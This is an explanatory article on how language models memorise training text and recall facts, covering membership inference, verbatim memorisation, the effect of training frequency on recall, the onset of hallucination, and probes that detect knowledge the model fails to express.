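# Can a language model's activations show what it memorised, and do they predict its factual errors?

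## What do memorisation, membership, familiarity and recall mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, and it can then answer questions about people, places and events without looking anything up. Some facts appeared in those documents thousands of times, some once and some never, but the model will often answer questions about all of them in the same confident tone. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, looking for signs of what the training data contained and whether the answer is right. Their work relies on four terms that have different meanings but are easy to confuse: memorisation, membership, familiarity and recall.

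### Tokens, layers and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

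Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't keep a list of the documents or mark statements as true or false. Later stages teach the model to hold a conversation and, in many cases, to abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge rather than for safety reasons.

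Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

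Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. The weights stay fixed after training and hold whatever the model retains of its training data. Activations can therefore carry a trace of a training text only if the weights produce different activations for it than they would if the text had not been in the training data.

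### Probes and AUROC

Researchers usually look for such a difference by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. They run the model on a few thousand labelled examples, record the residual stream $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and fit coefficients $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. Then they test the probe on new examples. For error detection, the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", and the probe has to predict whether a new answer is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*).

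The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (often just AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores six passages to detect which were in the training data. The three that were get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three that were not get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each passage from the first group with each from the second gives nine pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores in the second group, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The probe therefore orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.0.

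AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the threshold between "yes" and "no", but it also ignores how common the positive cases are, which can mislead. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 20% of the right ones will flag 40 errors and 190 correct answers. Many papers therefore also report the share of positives a detector catches when false alarms are limited to 1% of the negatives.

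A high score shows only that something separates the two groups, and it may not be the property in the label. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example: if every training text began with "The quick, brown fox jumps" and no other text did, a detector could identify training texts almost perfectly without using the model at all. Even when a probe does detect the labelled property, it shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers try steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

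### Membership and verbatim memorisation

Membership means that a given text was in the training data, so it depends on what counts as the same text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models, collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still finished about 40% of the deleted sequences. Most of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, or were predictable anyway, like a passage that counts upwards. When the team also deleted passages that overlapped only in part, the figure fell to about 1%. The models had therefore completed text outside their training data if membership requires an exact copy, but mostly had not if partial overlap is enough.

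Membership inference is the attempt to decide from the trained model alone whether a passage was in its training data. Wang and colleagues tested six published methods on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and training order are public. They took models partway through training and compared passages the model had already processed with passages it had not yet reached. Because the order was shuffled, the two groups should not differ systematically in other ways, such as how familiar their wording is. Across five model sizes, every method scored between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance. These methods can therefore fail to detect a passage that was in the data, but the passage may still leave a trace. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs much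 more computation and scored just under 0.7 on models with ordinary training.

Verbatim memorisation is a fact about the model, namely that it can reproduce a training passage word for word. The standard test takes 100 tokens from the passage, gives the model the first 50 and looks at whether it produces the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, compute the probability of that exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The product shrinks fast. Even if the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, all 50 come out right only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$), so a high probability for a long passage is strong evidence that the model has stored it. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had not memorised most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though, had memorised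 *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the team got nearly the whole book out of it from a prompt of a few opening words. (It is also a book of fiction, which is a reminder that faithful recitation and truth are separate matters.)

Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can guess it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B by giving it the openings of Wikipedia passages and checking whether it reproduced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages that were not in it, so nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

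Membership and memorisation differ in practice as well as in definition, because a model can be trained on a passage without memorising it. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models whose developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the pretraining data up to 128 times each. They found no verbatim memorisation of these passages, even with prompts of 5,000 tokens. Ordinary models may well behave differently, because these were trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective so that the model never learns an unbroken run. Hayes and colleagues found a gap between membership and memorisation without any such precaution. Their attack could detect slight differences in how the model scored training passages, even when the model was very unlikely to recite them. Of the 1,000 passages the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but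 even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to obtain with 90% confidence.

### Familiarity, encoding and recall

Most questions to a model are about subjects rather than passages. Familiarity is an internal signal that separates subjects the model recognises from ones it does not. To study it, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it gets every fact wrong. They concede that these labels are rough, since a model may correctly guess a fact about a subject it doesn't know or miss one about a subject it does. Other experiments use fabricated entities, which are invented names the model cannot have learned anything about.

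A model can recognise a subject without having the fact being asked for. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of" should continue with "Honolulu", but Cheang and colleagues point out that a model familiar with his name may continue with "Chicago", a city that appears beside it very often in training text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude can recognise a person's name, have no other information about the person, and still invent an answer.

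A correct answer is not proof of knowledge, because a model can also produce one with no information about the subject. Cheang and colleagues give the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about any such person may complete with "Portland". Some Brenda Johnston presumably was born in Portland. If the prompt were about her, the model would produce the same answer in the same way, and a grader would mark it correct.

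In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish the facts a model has stored from those it can produce on request. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting, usually one that resembles its training text. In their test, the model sees a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, and must either continue the passage or answer a question about it. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task. Recall means producing an encoded fact in reply to an ordinary question. The model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes on four questions, which cover two wordings and both directions.

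Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly name the venue when asked about Oasis, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact is in the weights, but the model doesn't recall it in response to the second question. Calderon and colleagues do not let models reason step by step during the encoding test, because a right answer might then come from inference or an educated guess. They acknowledge that a model may still store a fact when it fails the test. Because the test infers encoding from behaviour, failing it is weaker evidence that a fact is missing than passing it is that the fact is encoded.

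### How a transformer recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues gave the best-known account of what happens inside a model during successful recall. They studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 28-layer open model, using about 1,200 prompts for each, all of which the model completed correctly. Cheang and colleagues summarise the account in three stages, using the Obama prompt as an example.

First, in the early layers, the residual stream at "Obama", the last token of the name, fills with information associated with him, though very little of it concerns birthplaces yet. Geva and colleagues observed this enrichment by translating the vector at the last token of a name into vocabulary words. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia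 paragraphs about it. Switching off the early MLPs at the last token of the name in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, attention has to move information from "Obama" to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model makes its prediction. By this point, the vector at "of" already encodes from the rest of the prompt that the answer should be a city of birth. In the middle and upper layers, "of" attends to the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked that link across a window of neighbouring layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking the link to the other words of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%.

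In the last stage, extraction, the late layers promote "Honolulu" from everything the model holds about Obama. This stage does select the answer, because in GPT-2 the right answer ranked, on average, only about thousandth among the words in the subject's own vector but first in what attention wrote to the final position. Attention produced the answer this way for 68% of the prompts, so carrying the information and extracting the answer are often a single operation, and the division into stages is partly a simplification.

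The first stage is less uniform across models than the original work suggested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Alibaba's Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for this difference is somewhat inconsistent, because one way of disabling those attention layers had little effect and only a blunter one supported the finding. In all of these models, though, the last token of the subject's name is an important site, and Ferrando and colleagues look for familiarity there.

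An account based only on correct answers doesn't explain what happens when a model answers "Chicago", or when it has no information about Brenda Johnston to enrich. This raises two questions. What do a model's activations show about its past exposure to a text, name or fact? And what does that exposure imply about whether an answer is correct? Both questions would be easier to answer if developers generally published their training data. Many do not, so researchers often use a subject's popularity, usually measured by views of its Wikipedia page, in place of a count of how often it appeared in the training data.

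## How does the number of times a fact appears in training affect recall?

Language models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones. Measuring the difference requires counting how often each fact appeared in training, which is hard because the training text runs to hundreds of gigabytes and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, rather than searching for the facts themselves. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would confuse people and places that share a name, so they used entity linking, which matches each name to a unique identifier for the person,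 place or thing it refers to. Linking 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The paper then compares the counts with the accuracy of open models on two collections of factual questions. On one of them, TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters (individual weights), correctly answered about 25% of the questions when about ten training documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

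The counts are rough. Of the 300 matching documents the team read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no help. Still, it seems to matter that the two names appear together. Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, but neither of those counts predicted accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

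Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators, who could see the relevant background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents.

They also ran an experiment to test whether the number of documents affects accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on). Then they deleted every document that mentioned both entities of any of these questions and trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that had had many documents. It hardly changed on rare questions, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Some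 of the drop may come from that, but the result is much better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

### Popularity as a substitute

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues could not directly count the documents relevant to each question. They estimated the counts by scaling up those from a public dataset. This approach has some support, because ranking the questions by document count gave similar results across the five datasets they examined (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

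In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a substitute for counts from training data, which are harder to obtain. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they wrote that includes many about obscure subjects. The strongest version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. The correlation between popularity and correctness was roughly 0.4 for that model and about 0.1 for a small open model, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained.

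Part of the reason is that some questions don't require recall. Accuracy on questions about a film's director rose steadily with the film's popularity, but accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high regardless of popularity, because the name often reveals the country. Models also defaulted to common answers, such as "red" when asked for a colour. A correct answer about an obscure subject may therefore be a guess, as "Portland" might be for Brenda Johnston.

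### Exposure and forgetting

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how a model learns a fact during training, which comparisons between finished models cannot show. The team took partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model with public training data, and resumed pretraining on the original text with added passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, here about 4 million tokens, and adjusts its weights. Throughout, the team measured the log probability that the model gave to the right ending of test sentences about the invented facts. On this scale, a tenfold rise in probability counts as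 the same increase whether it starts at one in a million or one in a hundred.

Each exposure raised the log probability of the fact over the next several training steps, after which it fell until the next exposure. The model learned a fact by accumulating these gains faster than it lost them. It outputs the right answer once the accumulated gains make that answer more probable than the alternatives.

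The losses followed a simple pattern. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the accumulated gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak. Then, approximately,

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) = -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26, so the model loses between 14% and 26% of the original gain with every tenfold increase in the waiting time. It loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting therefore slows down, but under this formula the gain still eventually reaches zero.

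Some invented numbers show why this is bad for rare facts. Suppose the right answer to a question starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each exposure multiplies it by 2.5. Suppose this boost loses a fifth of its original size, on the logarithmic scale, with every tenfold increase in steps, so that 80% is left after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and nothing after 100,000. Suppose also that the boosts add up and fade independently, which is a simplification. A fact that appears every 1,000 steps will have about 100 partly faded boosts, together equal to 8.4 fresh ones. They raise the answer's probability to about 22%, which may well make it the model's first choice. If the fact appears every 10,000 steps, the boosts equal only 0.7 of a fresh one, and the probability stays near 2 in 10,000. If it appears every 200,000 steps, each boost vanishes before the next one arrives, so the probability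 returns to 1 in 10,000 every time, however long training continues.

Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between appearances at which a model can still accumulate a fact the learnability threshold. In the invented example it is 100,000 steps. For the real model, their fitted lines reached zero after between 70 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training, the wording and the type of test sentence. If a fact appears only two or three times in a run of several trillion tokens, the gaps between appearances could easily be longer than that. However, they offer the threshold as a hypothesis, and the estimates rely heavily on extrapolation. They followed the facts for about 1,500 steps after the last exposures, while the lines take at least 17,000 steps to reach zero. If forgetting levels off before the lines reach zero, a single exposure might leave a permanent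 trace.

The threshold also depends on batch size. With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, was dozens of times shorter. Repeating a fact in identical words raised the log probability more than paraphrasing it did, even on reworded test sentences. But the model forgot the identical repetitions faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had produced about the same improvement.

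A model can also stop giving a fact in its answers even though the fact keeps much of the log probability it gained in training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one new fact after another. Some of the facts taught by repeating a statement no longer appeared in the model's answer to any test question, but they had kept about 69% of their original gain in log probability. When asked about these facts, the model usually gave the newest fact it had learned instead.

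### Counts from models with open training data

More recent studies use models whose entire training data is public, so they can compare exposure with recall directly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested saved copies of OLMo-7B from throughout its training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, the researchers counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was already 0.95 after 30,000 steps (about 125 billion tokens), and was 0.93 after 400,000 steps (about 1.7 trillion tokens). The model's accuracy in English was around 80% at step 50,000 and barely improved between then and step 400,000.

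On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a similar curve when they controlled how often each fact appeared. They trained models from scratch on text that included invented facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was at chance for facts left out of the text and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Since the models could not guess these facts or learn them anywhere else, the exposures must have caused the improvement.

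Frequency predicts recall of individual facts much less well than the correlation of 0.95 might suggest, because that correlation is with a probability of recall, which is an average over many facts. Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule for each language: predict that the model will recall a fact if its count is above a threshold, chosen to give the most correct predictions. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule was right 82% of the time, which is hardly better than ignoring frequency. In a version of the test that left out facts with identical names in several languages, the rule was correct for 751 of 914 English facts, and predicting "recalled" every time would have been correct for 747. In Arabic, where the model failed on most facts, the rule was correct for only one more fact out of 1,197 than predicting "not recalled" every time.

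Only 18 of those 914 English facts fell below the threshold, so the rule was tested on few rare facts. On the full English set, the model missed 205 facts that were above the threshold and recalled seven that were below it. For facts about well-documented subjects, which are what most people ask about, a high count is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

Counting mentions more carefully predicts recall somewhat better. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after marking every mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones. For example, their software links "the team" in an article about a quarterback to the Buffalo Bills, and it distinguishes the Bills from the city of Buffalo. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either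 one alone. It also predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did, even for models trained on much more than Wikipedia. Popularity is therefore a usable but noisy substitute for exposure, and a study that relies on it may underestimate how closely recall follows the training data.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested their largest model, with 1 billion parameters, every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had learned and forgotten. They grouped facts by how often the subject and answer had appeared together during each interval. The model learned more of the frequent facts but also forgot more of them. In total, it learned 8% of the facts that had appeared together at most ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared together more than a thousand times. This may be partly because a model can only forget what it has already learned, but frequent exposure didn't always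 prevent forgetting.

### When hallucinations appear

The same learning process also affects how a model handles subjects that were not in its training data. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The details were random, so the models could not infer one from another. The tests used sentences that had not appeared in training for that person, which ruled out verbatim memorisation.

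The models learned in three phases. They first quickly learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Then they stopped improving for a long time. During this plateau they had still learned nothing about individuals, but they were forming the attention link between name and answer that trained models use for recall. In the third phase, they learned who was born where. Until the attention link exists, it is hard for the training procedure to attribute errors to the name, which makes it hard for the model to store facts about the person. When the team gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

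Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. A model can do no better for these people than to give each city a probability that matches how common it is, and during the plateau the models did roughly this. Soon after they began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to hallucinate, giving high probability to particular wrong answers about people they had not seen. Their predictions for these people became worse than if they had relied on city frequencies alone. The biographies contained no false statements that could have taught the models these answers.

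On average, the models were still less confident about people who were not in their training data than about people who were. A detector might be able to use this difference to tell invented answers from recalled ones, at least in a 44-million-parameter model trained only on biographies. Zucchet and colleagues expect the gap to shrink if a model of the same size has to store more people, because similar names would become harder to tell apart, but they did not test this.

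When these models were later trained on new people, their accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while they had learned very little about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was to the facts stored in the MLPs. Extra training on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data did not cause the same collapse, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%. A few exposures during pretraining can evidently make a fact easier to strengthen later, even when the model cannot yet recall it reliably.

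### What frequency leaves unexplained

Facts that appear equally often in training can be worded differently. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts whose two entities were mentioned together more than a thousand times, the ones the model answered correctly had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference, because nearly all their mentions used both names. This is only a correlation, and nobody has yet tested it by retraining a model with the pronouns replaced by names.

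The language of the text matters far more. In a 360-million-parameter model that Gaber and colleagues trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language counted for only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. To find out why, they trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the token number assigned to each word. Seeing a fact in one copy did not improve recall in the other. The total number of times a fact appears can therefore be badly misleading if most of the documents containing it are in a different language from the question.

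Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer between languages. OLMo correctly answered hundreds of questions in languages such as Arabic and Korean about facts that were rare or absent in its training text in those languages. They attribute this mainly to English text, because the model's activations for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. But the correct answers were concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, where a model can score well by guessing. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on the invented facts that Gaber and colleagues used.

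Recall also depends on when a fact appears in training. In the synthetic biographies, text from before the end of the plateau contributed little to the model's final recall. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, apparently because the model could learn the attention link from the common cases and then apply it to everyone. With too much imbalance, the model didn't learn the facts about rare people, so training worked best when it started with a subset of people and added the rest later. The Wikipedia models learned the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and the most about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

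Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found little improvement. On the 4,000 least popular questions, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Gottesman and colleagues found that extra size helped with facts that had at least 100 joint mentions but did little for the rest. Kandpal and colleagues found steady but very slow gains on rare questions. By their extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest one had, to match humans on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

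Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer. The models got 79–89% of facts right when there were at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26–33% of the others. For each of the four model designs, the larger version did better on the less frequent facts, but size made no consistent difference on the frequent ones.

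Some of this conflict comes from different definitions of "rare", since Christoph and colleagues class a fact with 500 sentences as infrequent and Gottesman and colleagues would class it as frequent. Definitions can't explain all of it, because the larger models also did better on facts with 128 sentences or fewer. The tests also differ. Christoph and colleagues had the models rank a fixed list of answers, which can detect a rise in the right answer's probability that is too small to change what a model writes when it answers freely.

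All of these models are small or old by current standards, and the extrapolation from BLOOM in particular seems to underestimate how much a model can store. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts in their test. The share encoded differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, although the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

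## Are wrong answers missing from the model, or stored but not reached?

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but still get many questions about those facts wrong. Accuracy scores cannot explain this because they don't distinguish facts the model never stored from facts it stored but failed to produce. Missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while failures to produce stored facts call for better ways of using what the model already has.

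### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to test whether a fact that a model gets wrong is missing from the model or stored but not reached. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

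The two encoding questions include the passage that leads up to the bassist's name, and the four knowledge questions leave it out. The answer to a direct question is the name that comes later in the article (the bassist), and the answer to a reverse question is the earlier one (the band). The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

The model answers each question eight times. It has to pass only one of the encoding questions to count as encoding a fact, but all four knowledge questions to count as "knowing" it. One success is enough to suggest that the fact is stored, but robust recall should not depend on how the question is asked. A model that passes three of the four knowledge questions therefore does not count as "knowing" the fact.

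Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking, which is text that a model generates before its final answer. This produced more than 4 million answers and sorted each model's facts into five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Recall failure:** it encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
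- **Direct recall:** it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
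|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With thinking turned off, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Many of these failures result from the strict definition of knowing, which requires correct answers to reverse questions as well as direct ones. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded, so about half of its failures came only from reverse questions.

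Gemini 3 Pro's difficulty with rare facts lies more in recalling them than in encoding them. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Multiplying the rates gives direct recall of 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. In a model this strong, the effect of frequency that document-count studies found may therefore come mostly from recall.

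Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts and directly recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. That share rose from 6% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They conclude that scale improves encoding more than recall, because recall failures became more common as the models grew. But recall failures rose partly because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall.

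### Could the model be guessing from the passage?

The encoding test gives the model a lot of help, because the typical passage is about 100 words long and every detail in it narrows down the answer. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject facts that were too easy to guess, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidate answers passed the checks at this stage. But a stronger model may guess answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as hard.

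Two results are some evidence against widespread guessing. Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers are not obvious from the text. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%, which rules out lucky guesses but not guesses that a passage makes almost inevitable for a capable model. A more direct check would use comparable passages about facts that arose after the model's training, which the model could complete only by guessing.

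The choice of Wikipedia probably matters more. Developers tend to favour it as training data, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from the first paragraph of an encyclopedia article. We therefore can't use the 95–98% figure to judge how much a model has stored about, for example, a local court case or an obscure technical manual.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a passage was in the training data. After Liu and colleagues deleted passages that overlapped even partly with the test text, their model could still continue a numbered list of US presidents with the right names and dates, presumably because it had learned them from other texts. A model that completes a Wikipedia passage may likewise have learned the fact without training on that passage.

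Much smaller hints can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and had them complete it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement did not come simply from starting the answer for the model.

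Even one token carries information, however, so Sok and colleagues do not treat every corrected error as a recall failure. They also compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models continued the right start more confidently. This is better evidence of stored knowledge, because a model with no knowledge of the answer should continue both with similar confidence.

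In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test with words. They asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When they added that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. They also tested six models on English words that each model had failed to name in 21 attempts. Giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with another attempt without the letter. But Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the letter helps a model retrieve the word or just search for something that fits. The same doubt applies to WikiProfile's much longer passages.

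### Answers that a probe ranks first but the model never gives

Activations provide a different kind of evidence. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge as knowledge that appears in a model's internal computations but not in its output probabilities. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing.

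They then scored every answer in several ways. The external scores used only output probabilities, such as how likely the model was to produce the answer, or to reply "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. They measured knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher, which is much like an AUROC for a single question.

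One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them put the correct answer first in three pairs, ranking by its "True" replies did so in five, and ranking by the probe did so in all eight.

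Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because the team trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores involved no such training. But its correct training examples were answers the model gave by default, so it had no obvious reason to learn to favour answers the model almost never produces. A perfect ranking is also weaker evidence when there are few candidates. A random ordering of the six Volvo answers would put both correct ones on top one time in 15. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a perfect ranking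 on a question with hundreds of different wrong answers.

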